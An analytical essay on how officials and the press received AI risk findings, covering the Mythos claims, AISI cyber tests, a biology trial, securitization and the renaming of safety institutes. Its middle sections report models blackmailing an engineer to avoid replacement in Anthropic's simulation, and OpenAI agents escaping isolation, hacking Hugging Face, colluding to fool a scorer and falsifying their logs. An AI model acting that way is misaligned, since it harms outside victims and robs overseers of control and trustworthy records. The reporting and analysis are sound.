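- The early International Business Times story has "NSA warns" under its headline. The NSA had not warned anyone. A senator had repeated what he said its director told him.
- On social media the claim became "NSA confirms a breach", as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts.

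By then the claim no longer mentioned the test or the senator. A second-hand remark about an exercise had become an official admission that somebody had hacked the agency. Each change made the claim shorter and made it sound more authoritative, which is probably why people passed it on.

Joshi corrected the story on X on 21 June. He wrote that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that corrections like his often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim.

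Two days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which SecurityWeek carried in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them within that time.

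Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, rightly stressed this difference and warned readers that the account came from one anonymous person. But she also wrote that nobody was claiming any real system had been compromised, and Warner, taken at face value, did claim that. The official did not deny that Mythos exploited the flaws later. The claim that Mythos only found some flaws therefore sounds more responsible than the claim that it broke in, but is no better supported.

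### What is known about the briefing

Warner's remarks are on the record. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press. The claim that a test took place is well supported, because the anonymous official's account fits earlier reporting, such as eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks.

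What Rudd told Warner is disputed. An update that circulated under Joshi's name cites a US official who thought Warner had misunderstood Rudd. In that version, Rudd did contrast hours with weeks, but he was describing a red-team exercise on internal networks. The supposed misunderstanding is unclear, since Warner's sentence doesn't mention an attack from outside.

The rest is conjecture. Joshi's remark about other tools was an inference, as his "surely" suggests. Many people assumed that the testers had started the model inside the networks. No official has confirmed that assumption, though it is plausible because agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the internet.

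An analyst could fairly write that, according to one unnamed official, Mythos quickly found weaknesses in some sensitive government systems during an authorised test. That would be useful evidence of how vulnerable such targets are, because the systems were real and their owners presumably tried hard to protect them, but it would not be evidence that an enemy could do the same. A hostile intelligence service would still need a comparable model and a way onto the network, and the testers may have had both from the start.

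### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, the day after Joshi's correction, the Five Eyes countries warned that AI capability of this kind was "months" away. A timeframe is more useful to planners than an adjective, but only if they know what is expected to happen. A model that could take over a small, undefended network had already appeared in April, so the warning has to concern a later development, such as a model that can beat active defenders, or criminals getting a model equivalent to the April one.

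UK AISI's published results support the first of these more strongly. OpenAI's model had equalled the April score by May, and other developers will presumably follow. The institute also measured the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If the length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about sixfold in a year.

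The published evidence does not show whether or when a model could beat good defences. The longest estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how much better they are. In May the AI Security Institute wrote that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold or how it would perform against defended, real-world systems. The agencies' claim of "months" is therefore stronger than the institute, Britain's own testing centre, was willing to make in public. The agencies may have had secret evidence for the claim, but outside readers can't count unseen evidence in its favour.

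More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also told the US government that it had made too much of Mythos, whose models they called "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were objecting to the export restrictions, and some had a commercial interest because they sell products that depend on such models. If they are right, one company having Mythos is less alarming than the number of people who already have something similar. A country deciding how quickly to repair its hospitals' computers would then be wrong to assume it had "months".

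### A trial that supports two opposite headlines

Most of the distortion in the Mythos story came from retelling, but even a careful writer can mislead without making a factual error, as a biology trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 shows. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work either with AI models or with the internet alone, to test whether AI would help novices carry out laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus.

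The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the whole core sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

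A biosecurity official might therefore read either of these sentences:

In a randomised trial, novices who used AI were no more likely to complete the laboratory work than novices who used only the internet.

> In a randomised trial, researchers estimated that AI raised novices' chances of success at a typical laboratory task by about 40 per cent.

Both are accurate, but the first might reasonably lead the official to spend the money on something else, while the second might lead him to ask why these models are on sale.

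He needs to know why the two differ. So few people finished the whole sequence that the main measure could detect only a very large effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but its interval includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling, and the researchers calculated it after the trial. The fairest summary is that AI did not turn these novices into competent laboratory workers, but may have helped them somewhat with individual tasks.

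A different measure can produce a much more frightening number. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in UK AISI's studies, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. This is well above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, but the two findings do not contradict each other, because writing a good plan and carrying it out are different skills.

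Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, so their result is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice. The result also doesn't cover trained biologists, who may worry an analyst more. Biologists would make fewer of the practical mistakes that stopped the novices, and might gain more from good advice.

### Rewriting the UK AISI result

Suppose a researcher has to explain the Mythos Preview tests to an intelligence reader at the end of May 2026. A bad note might read like this:

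> UK government testing confirms that Anthropic's Mythos AI can take over an entire corporate network without human help 60% of the time. Hostile states and criminals could soon use it to cripple hospitals and power stations. The threat is doubling every few months. Ministers should restrict access to these models immediately.

Most of this comes from something true, and it is easy to read. Here is a better version:

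> In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version in April. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders. It is likely that the model could take over a real network that is small, poorly defended and already open to the attacker. Confidence in this judgement is moderate, because the institute is independent of the developer and published its methods, but used only two simulated networks. The results do not show whether the model could defeat a well-defended network. Anthropic has given the model only to vetted partners, and the institute did not examine whether any hostile group has access to it or intends to use it. GPT-5.5, from another developer, completed the same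 simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so a group might not need this particular model. A successful test against active defenders, or evidence that a hostile group has a comparable model, would make the threat more serious.

The better note is more than twice as long, which a busy official may resent. If the official reads only one sentence, it should be the one that begins "It is likely", because it contains both the judgement and its conditions.

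The revision drops "confirms" because a test on a simulated network cannot confirm what would happen on a real one. It replaces "60%" with "6 of 10" because readers can't tell from a percentage how few attempts there were. "Without human help" was misleading, since people chose the target and gave the model access to it. An official at a cyber agency would notice this at once, because his defences are often meant to stop attackers from getting in.

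The bad note's writer imagined the hostile states and criminals. They may well exist, but UK AISI did not look for them, and "could soon" specifies neither a probability nor a date. The better note states what is known about access and leaves intent to people with intelligence on particular groups. It also omits the hospitals and power stations. The newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, but that network was also undefended and simulated, so the result does not justify mentioning power stations.

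The claim that "the threat is doubling every few months" combines two different tests. The doubling refers to the length of the separate, shorter tasks that models can complete, and UK AISI did not calculate it from the network simulation. Task length is also only a measure of capability. The threat depends on who has the model and how well the targets defend themselves too, and nobody has measured how fast the threat as a whole is growing.

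The better note gives the reported facts first and the judgement in its own paragraph, so a reader who distrusts the judgement can still use the facts. It uses "likely" as Directive 203 defines it and states the confidence level in a separate sentence, as the directive requires. The last paragraph describes the new information to look out for. The directive also rules out the recommendation to ministers. A researcher outside government may make one, but it belongs in a separate document, so that a reader who disagrees with the policy can still accept the evidence.

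## How do officials receive findings about AI escaping human control?

Threat assessments focus on adversaries, but a finding about loss of control usually concerns a system that belongs to the reader's own side. A comparable case is the American submarine *Tang*, which sank in October 1944 after one of its own torpedoes ran in a circle and hit it. That torpedo was as deadly as a Japanese one, but it was a matter for engineers. A naval intelligence officer had no reason to assess it, because it had no intent and belonged to his own navy.

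Besides the missing intent, AI presents another difficulty: the company that built the system holds most of the evidence, and an agency that watches foreign powers does not normally investigate American companies. The officials who read the agency's reports also have fewer remedies. They can sanction or deter a hostile government, but with AI they would have to regulate a company that they may be relying on to stay ahead of such a government.

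Researchers have a possible substitute for intent, which they call propensity. It means how often a model does something harmful when it has the means and the chance. An analyst could use propensity in place of intent in the formula. But propensity varies with the situation, so the rate in one test may be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Lawyers face the same problem. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent. He urged them to consider strict liability for AI agents that injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Such a rule, which has no equivalent in intelligence analysis, would make the developer pay whether or not anyone had been careless.

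### The model as an insider threat

To a security official, an insider threat is a person with legitimate access to an organisation who uses it to do harm, such as an engineer who copies secret files before he resigns. Anthropic borrowed the term in June 2025 for a study called "Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats". (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

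According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. They gave each model a harmless business goal, let it read sensitive information and allowed it to send emails without approval. They then had the company either plan to replace the model with a newer version or change direction in a way that clashed with the model's goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to what the researchers called "malicious insider behaviors" when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

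The best-known version came from an earlier Anthropic test, which Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail him.

The researchers invented the companies, planted the affair and left the model only one way to reach its goal, and few real offices are arranged like this. The study is therefore good evidence that models from every developer can behave this way, but not of how often they would do so at work. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) mentioned the simulation and the pressure in its summary, but wrote that leading models "will choose" harmful actions, omitting the qualifier "in at least some cases". The artificial design doesn't make the result an upper limit either. A comment on the forum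 version of *Agentic Misalignment* acknowledges that models may eagerly act unethically in situations nobody has tried yet.

The comparison with an insider is useful because many standard precautions work whatever the insider's motive. An employer can give workers only the access their jobs need, require a second person to approve dangerous actions, and keep logs that workers cannot edit, and all three precautions also apply to AI models.

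Employee vetting does not work on an AI model, because a model has no debts, foreign relatives or grudges for an investigator to find, and it cannot go to prison. Comparing a model to a disloyal employee also suggests a single individual, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, so replacing a misbehaving copy with another achieves nothing. An employer hires people whose characters are already formed, but a developer shapes its model's behavior through training, so the developer has to look for the fault in its own work.

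### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, presented loss of control as something closer to a new foreign power. In March 2025 he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee about five problems that would come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists them in this order:

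1. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon", such as the means for a devastating first cyber strike.
2. It might change the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at different speeds.
3. It might teach non-experts to develop dangerous weapons.
4. It might become autonomous enough to count as "an independent actor on the global stage".
5. The race to build it might make countries less secure and even start a war.

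Loss of control is the fourth of the five problems, and Mitre's example was a system skilled at programming that manages to "break out of the box". The other four concern what people and governments might do with AGI or in pursuit of it. He recommended that the government learn what the technology can do, look for military uses (including possible routes to a wonder weapon), and prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or China unexpectedly getting ahead.

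This is a sensible way to raise the subject with defence officials, who routinely prepare for contingencies without needing to think them likely. But a legislator could agree with everything Mitre said and still spend nearly all the money on the wonder weapon. The phrase "independent actor" also leaves out the earlier stage when the system is still running on its developer's computers and somebody could stop it, which is where the most serious incident of 2026 began.

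### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task, had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

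OpenAI said in its technical report that it had been measuring the cyber capabilities of an internal research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They began getting round the controls on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. It called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

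OpenAI had received earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

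Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Because of an error in the test, many agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer.

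Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for the answers to a test, under a heading that said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Wijk and colleagues, however, quoted agents that had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. The agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

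An analyst would rate these investigators well for access and independence, with some qualifications. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment and said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some drafting decisions.

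### Accident, sabotage or theft?

The word "accident" fits OpenAI's account of its own conduct. Nobody ordered the attack, several warnings went unheeded, and an accident investigator would know how to find out why. But an engineer who calculates the chance that three barriers will all fail usually assumes that nothing is searching for the gap in each of them. That assumption holds for steam in a power station, but these agents met a barrier, tried others and shared what they learned.

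"Sabotage" covers the tampering and concealment that "accident" leaves out, but it wrongly suggests that the agents wanted to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The word would also send a counter-intelligence officer looking for whoever directed the agents, which could waste a lot of time because nobody did.

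Officials who think of a frontier model as a dangerous asset, like a sample of smallpox, will worry about theft. Like Gladstone's weapons analogy, this view overlooks the system's own behaviour, which security against theft does not control, and OpenAI's account involves no theft.

The insider comparison best describes OpenAI's side of the incident, since the agents were working on its systems with its permission and went beyond what it allowed. For Hugging Face, they were ordinary outside intruders. Officials were therefore likely to see the incident differently depending on which company they had in mind.

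### How Congress described it

Before July, the House Committee on Homeland Security had discussed dangerous AI mainly as a tool of adversaries. In the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), its leaders asked three companies to testify about a partly autonomous Chinese cyber operation that Anthropic had reported. The chairman, Andrew Garbarino, wrote that the operation showed what a "capable and well-resourced state-sponsored cyber actor" could achieve with American AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*. Witnesses at a June 2026 hearing again warned about malicious actors and about Chinese attempts to copy American models, according to the committee's summary.

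Nobody had misused the models in the Hugging Face incident. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security's cybersecurity panel, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, they said they were concerned that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had not noticed in time (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). They then discussed the limits of guardrails against misuse, which is a real problem but a different one. The announcement of the letter called the event a "Serious AI Security Incident".

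Ten days later Ramirez also signed a letter from Greg Casar and 27 other House members, who told OpenAI that these were "no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" and could have serious implications for national security. Many of the 23 questions that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published could be asked about any breach, but others make sense only if the attacker is an AI. The members asked how the agents had acquired their objective, whether their reasoning mentioned avoiding shutdown, and whether any model had left notes for later versions of itself.

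Rep. Casar found OpenAI's reply insufficient. In a follow-up from his office, he stressed the company's "significant security errors", such as poor isolation. This emphasis is understandable because a company can correct such errors quickly and Congress can check that it has. Focusing on them also shifts attention from why the agents attacked another company to what allowed them to.

CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, separately asked about wider attempts by agents to evade safeguards. Hawley's interest went well beyond network security. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he drew on AI researchers' warnings about human extinction and asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue".

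Hawley chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, which held a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Both the title and the testimony combined loss of control over AI with attacks from outside. METR's president, Chris Painter, explained that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' larger effort to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that some models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described a person who had used AI to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

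Gaudette's case involved misuse, and ordinary precautions dealt with it. A senator who heard all three witnesses could easily think that better passwords would also help with the problem Hobbhahn described. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how anyone could monitor models whose reasoning people can no longer read, Hobbhahn replied that researchers had no reliable technical solution.

### The White House, the agencies and the security press

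The White House treated the summer's incidents mainly as a question of cybersecurity and competition. In August it met AI companies to finalise a security review for new models. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quotes Trump saying the government had to be careful, but should not restrict companies so much that "we come in second to China". Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the review would evaluate cybersecurity risks and that the administration did not plan to publish the details.

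This review would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It applies to models that a developer is about to release, and OpenAI described the model that drove most of the attack as a prototype it never intended to release. A check before release makes sense for misuse, because customers cannot misuse a model until they have access to it, but loss of control can begin months earlier, during training or testing.

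Defence and intelligence agencies have said much less publicly about the incident than Congress, though they may have studied it closely in secret. In October the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, spoke of the risk of not being first. The House letters contain no suggestion that a foreign government was involved in the attack, and in the Senate hearing China came up mainly as a reason not to slow down. So officials did not treat the incident as a foreign-intelligence problem. Most first saw it as a cyber incident, and some in Congress came to see it as a control failure as well.

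Reporters for security publications moved in the same direction. The Record's first story was about a breach and raised questions about liability and disclosure. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to solve this. The defence press was slower to leave its usual subjects. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), in Defense One, has an alarming headline, but the summary beneath it concerns the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy and companies' federal contracts. In November, Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), about the possibility of superintelligent AI within a year or so, and filed it under "Threats".

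### Do security readers neglect loss of control?

There is a good case that officials set aside findings about AI escaping human control in favor of more familiar concerns. As of March 2026, the annual threat assessments had not listed loss of control as a threat, and the White House responded to a failure inside a laboratory with a review of products. Even OpenAI's report makes it easy for security readers to focus on a familiar threat. One of its lessons is that "threat actors may adopt autonomous offensive agent collectives". An analyst short of time will probably copy that line first because it is about an adversary.

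Security officials could answer that they are not neglecting anything. They can't change how a company trains its models, but they can insist that it isolate them properly and act on its own alerts. Either measure might have stopped the July attack, and OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This defence is fair for the models of 2026, but it becomes weaker if later models get better at escaping and concealing what they did, as Hobbhahn expects.

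People who think 2026 changed officials' minds can point to the Senate hearing and Casar's questions. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked the senators' letters to growing concern in Washington about AI "eluding human control". The evidence of a change is strong for Congress, but there is little public evidence either way for the intelligence agencies. The 2027 annual threat assessment will be the first chance to see whether they list loss of control separately.

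Since June 2025, legislators had been able to read that models would sometimes act against the companies that deployed them, at least in simulations. They acted after a real company was attacked, in an incident with dates, stolen data and possibly a broken law, as in an ordinary cyber case. It will probably still be hard to get their attention with a loss-of-control finding that has no outside victim. For example, the agents' attempts to falsify their own records harmed no other company, but they matter a great deal to anyone who relies on such records to decide whether a model is safe.

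## What changes when safety is called security?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the minister in charge said its work would not change. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of what people gain by calling something a matter of security, a process it calls securitization. In this theory, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, and an audience that agrees will accept exceptional measures it would normally refuse.

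### How a securitizing claim works

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitization theory to American writing about AI. The theory has five parts: the speaker, the thing to be protected, the claimed threat to its survival, the audience, and the exceptional measures. Gladstone AI's report for the State Department has all five. Gladstone was the speaker, and the United States was the thing to be protected. The claimed threat was advanced AI, which Gladstone compared with weapons of mass destruction. The audience was the government, and the measures included a legal limit on computing power. Congress did not accept them, so in the theory's terms Gladstone made a securitizing move that failed.

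None of this shows whether Gladstone was right about the danger, since the theory applies equally well to a government that securitizes something harmless and one that ignores something lethal. Securitizing a threat doesn't necessarily mean exaggerating it, though some critics use the word that way. According to the theory, the method is still dangerous because an audience persuaded by talk of survival tends to ask fewer questions about the remedy. Wæver warned that states may use such talk to expand their own power without good reason.

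Officials can also talk about security without claiming that exceptional measures are needed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threats, which involves an adversary and an emergency, from that of risks, which involves conditions that might cause harm and precautions against them. They coded 25 texts by American officials, scientists and news organisations. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the President, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codes and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60 per cent and "regulation" 20.32 per cent.

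The contrast is real, but such counts partly reflect what the writers were asked to write about. The highest score for militarization, 43.7 per cent, went to a Congressional Research Service report called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and a report on that subject could hardly leave out the armed forces. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate shapes its language, and that the party in power may matter too. 25 texts are too few to separate the two effects.

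### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. He distinguished two kinds of security claim: national securitization, which aims to protect the country, and humanity securitization, which aims to protect humankind. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation.

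Suppose testers find that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An official protecting the nation might keep the result secret and try to stop a rival country from getting the model. An official who believed the same result but was protecting humanity would have a reason to warn the rival, because an epidemic that began there would probably reach his own country too.

There is no world government to act for humanity, so in Sears's account the outcome depends on the great powers. They may be able to agree if the humanity narrative prevails among them, but if the national one does, they put their own power first and the attempt to protect everyone fails. He named three conditions that decide which narrative wins: how stable the distribution of power is, how strong domestic groups are and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat.

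He studied in detail the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014. He looked more briefly at other cases, including nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer. He concluded that attempts to protect humanity fail when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger.

### Do Sears's cases apply to AI?

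The atomic case fits his argument best. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which was already working on a bomb, wanted the American ones destroyed first. Each side thought the other's plan would leave it exposed, and the talks failed.

But it is hard to tell from this case whether the national framing caused the failure. The two governments distrusted each other for reasons that had little to do with wording, and that distrust could have produced both the framing and the collapse of the talks. Sears's own first condition, the distribution of power, allows for this. If rivalry is the main cause of such failures, a researcher who writes "humanity" instead of "national security" will change very little.

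President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the aim was to keep such weapons from spreading to the country's adversaries. The Biological Weapons Convention came afterwards. Sears's critics can cite it as a case where a national calculation helped to produce an agreement that protected everybody, at least on paper. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing, which supports Sears's defenders.

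Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were of little military use to a country that had nuclear ones, which made them easy to give up. But AI is useful to armies and to almost everyone else, so a government that restrained itself would lose much more.

The outcome for AI was undecided when Sears wrote about it, and it still is. His shorter cases include some at least partial successes for the humanity narrative, such as the protection of the ozone layer. But the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer offered no country a military advantage, so that success is a weak guide to AI. Cases this different can suggest a mechanism more easily than they can establish a rule. Other scholars are unsure about the mechanism as well. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complains that existing studies struggle to explain why attempts to securitize nuclear weapons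 and climate change on behalf of humanity failed. The forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises work that builds on Sears, notes that when nuclear weapons were invented, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity at all. It says only that the lessons may "possibly" extend to AI. People certainly disagree about whether AI threatens humanity too.

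Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the result depends less on whom officials want to protect than on how they describe the threat and respond to it. A country that makes its developers block help with biological weapons also makes other countries safer, even if it acts only to protect itself. A country that thinks its rival is about to build a decisive AI system might bomb the rival's data centres. Their conclusion seems closer to the truth than a general rule against national framing. It also suggests a test for anyone writing to officials, which is whether the measure officials are likely to take would still help if the rival took it too. Better safeguards against misuse pass this test, unlike a faster weapons programme.

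A claim made on behalf of humanity can also do harm. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in their subtitle whether a policy based on such a claim would safeguard humanity or globalise power. If everyone's survival is at stake, a government can justify almost anything, including mass surveillance of anyone who might build a dangerous system.

### What the renamings changed

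Britain's institute opened in November 2023 to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early priorities included misuse, effects on society, and loss of control. When the government announced the institute's new name in February 2025, it stressed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also created a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The emphasis had moved from humanity to British citizens, and towards harms that people cause deliberately. But the institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

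In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI, while still writing guidance and testing models. The research-policy group SSTI noted that it was to be industry's main point of contact in the government. The Commerce Department also told it to compare American AI with foreign systems, look for hidden back doors in adversaries' models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

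The trade publication MeriTalk reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by complaining that officials had long imposed censorship and rules "under the guise of national security". This is an odd reason to give a testing centre a national security mission. Lutnick accused his predecessors of what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call a securitizing move, but he kept the security framing himself.

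Much of the security work began before the name changed. The earlier institute had set up a taskforce with experts from defence, energy, homeland security and other agencies to test AI for national security risks. The taskforce continued under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre.

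Under its new mandate, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that matters more than the centre's name. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the centre also uses the term to describe its work. In June 2025 a sceptic could have used the phrase to exclude loss of control, because the best evidence for that risk came from tests using invented companies and planted emails. That reading became much harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

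Another organization dropped the word "safety" from its name in May 2026, when NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), NIST said it would focus on innovation and adoption and continue "some of its previous work", but did not say which parts would end.

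The autumn renaming had a different cause. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The opening of its mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* nearly matches the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI".

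| Renaming | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2025 | "Safety"; work on bias and free speech | Tests of dangerous capabilities; research on loss of control | A team on criminal misuse |
| United States, June 2025 | "Safety" | Guidance, model testing, voluntary agreements, the taskforce | Comparisons with foreign AI; searches for back doors; opposition to foreign regulation |
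| United States, autumn 2026 | "AI" | Role as industry's contact; guidance; voluntary agreements | "Super Intelligence" |

TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one for now, but researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An analyst who reads about "SI risk" in a government paper now has to work out whether the writer means a chatbot used for fraud or a machine that could outwit its makers. Loss of control would be most dangerous in the second case.

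### "Safety" in American, European and Chinese documents

Renaming an institute relies on a difference in meaning between "safety" and "security", but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined how the term and its English equivalents appear in official documents from China, the European Union and the United States between 2023 and 2025. Their corpus includes the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but they do not state how many documents it contains.

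They moved a window of 15 words or phrases along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, if "safety" and "health" each appeared in 10 per cent of windows, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they appeared together in 5 per cent, the score would be about 0.54.

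In the European documents, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American documents it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342), and in the Chinese documents it was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that Europeans govern AI as a product to be certified, Americans as a system to be made reliable, and the Chinese as part of the social order. They argue that the three therefore regulate different things under the same name, which makes coordination harder than a clash of interests alone would.

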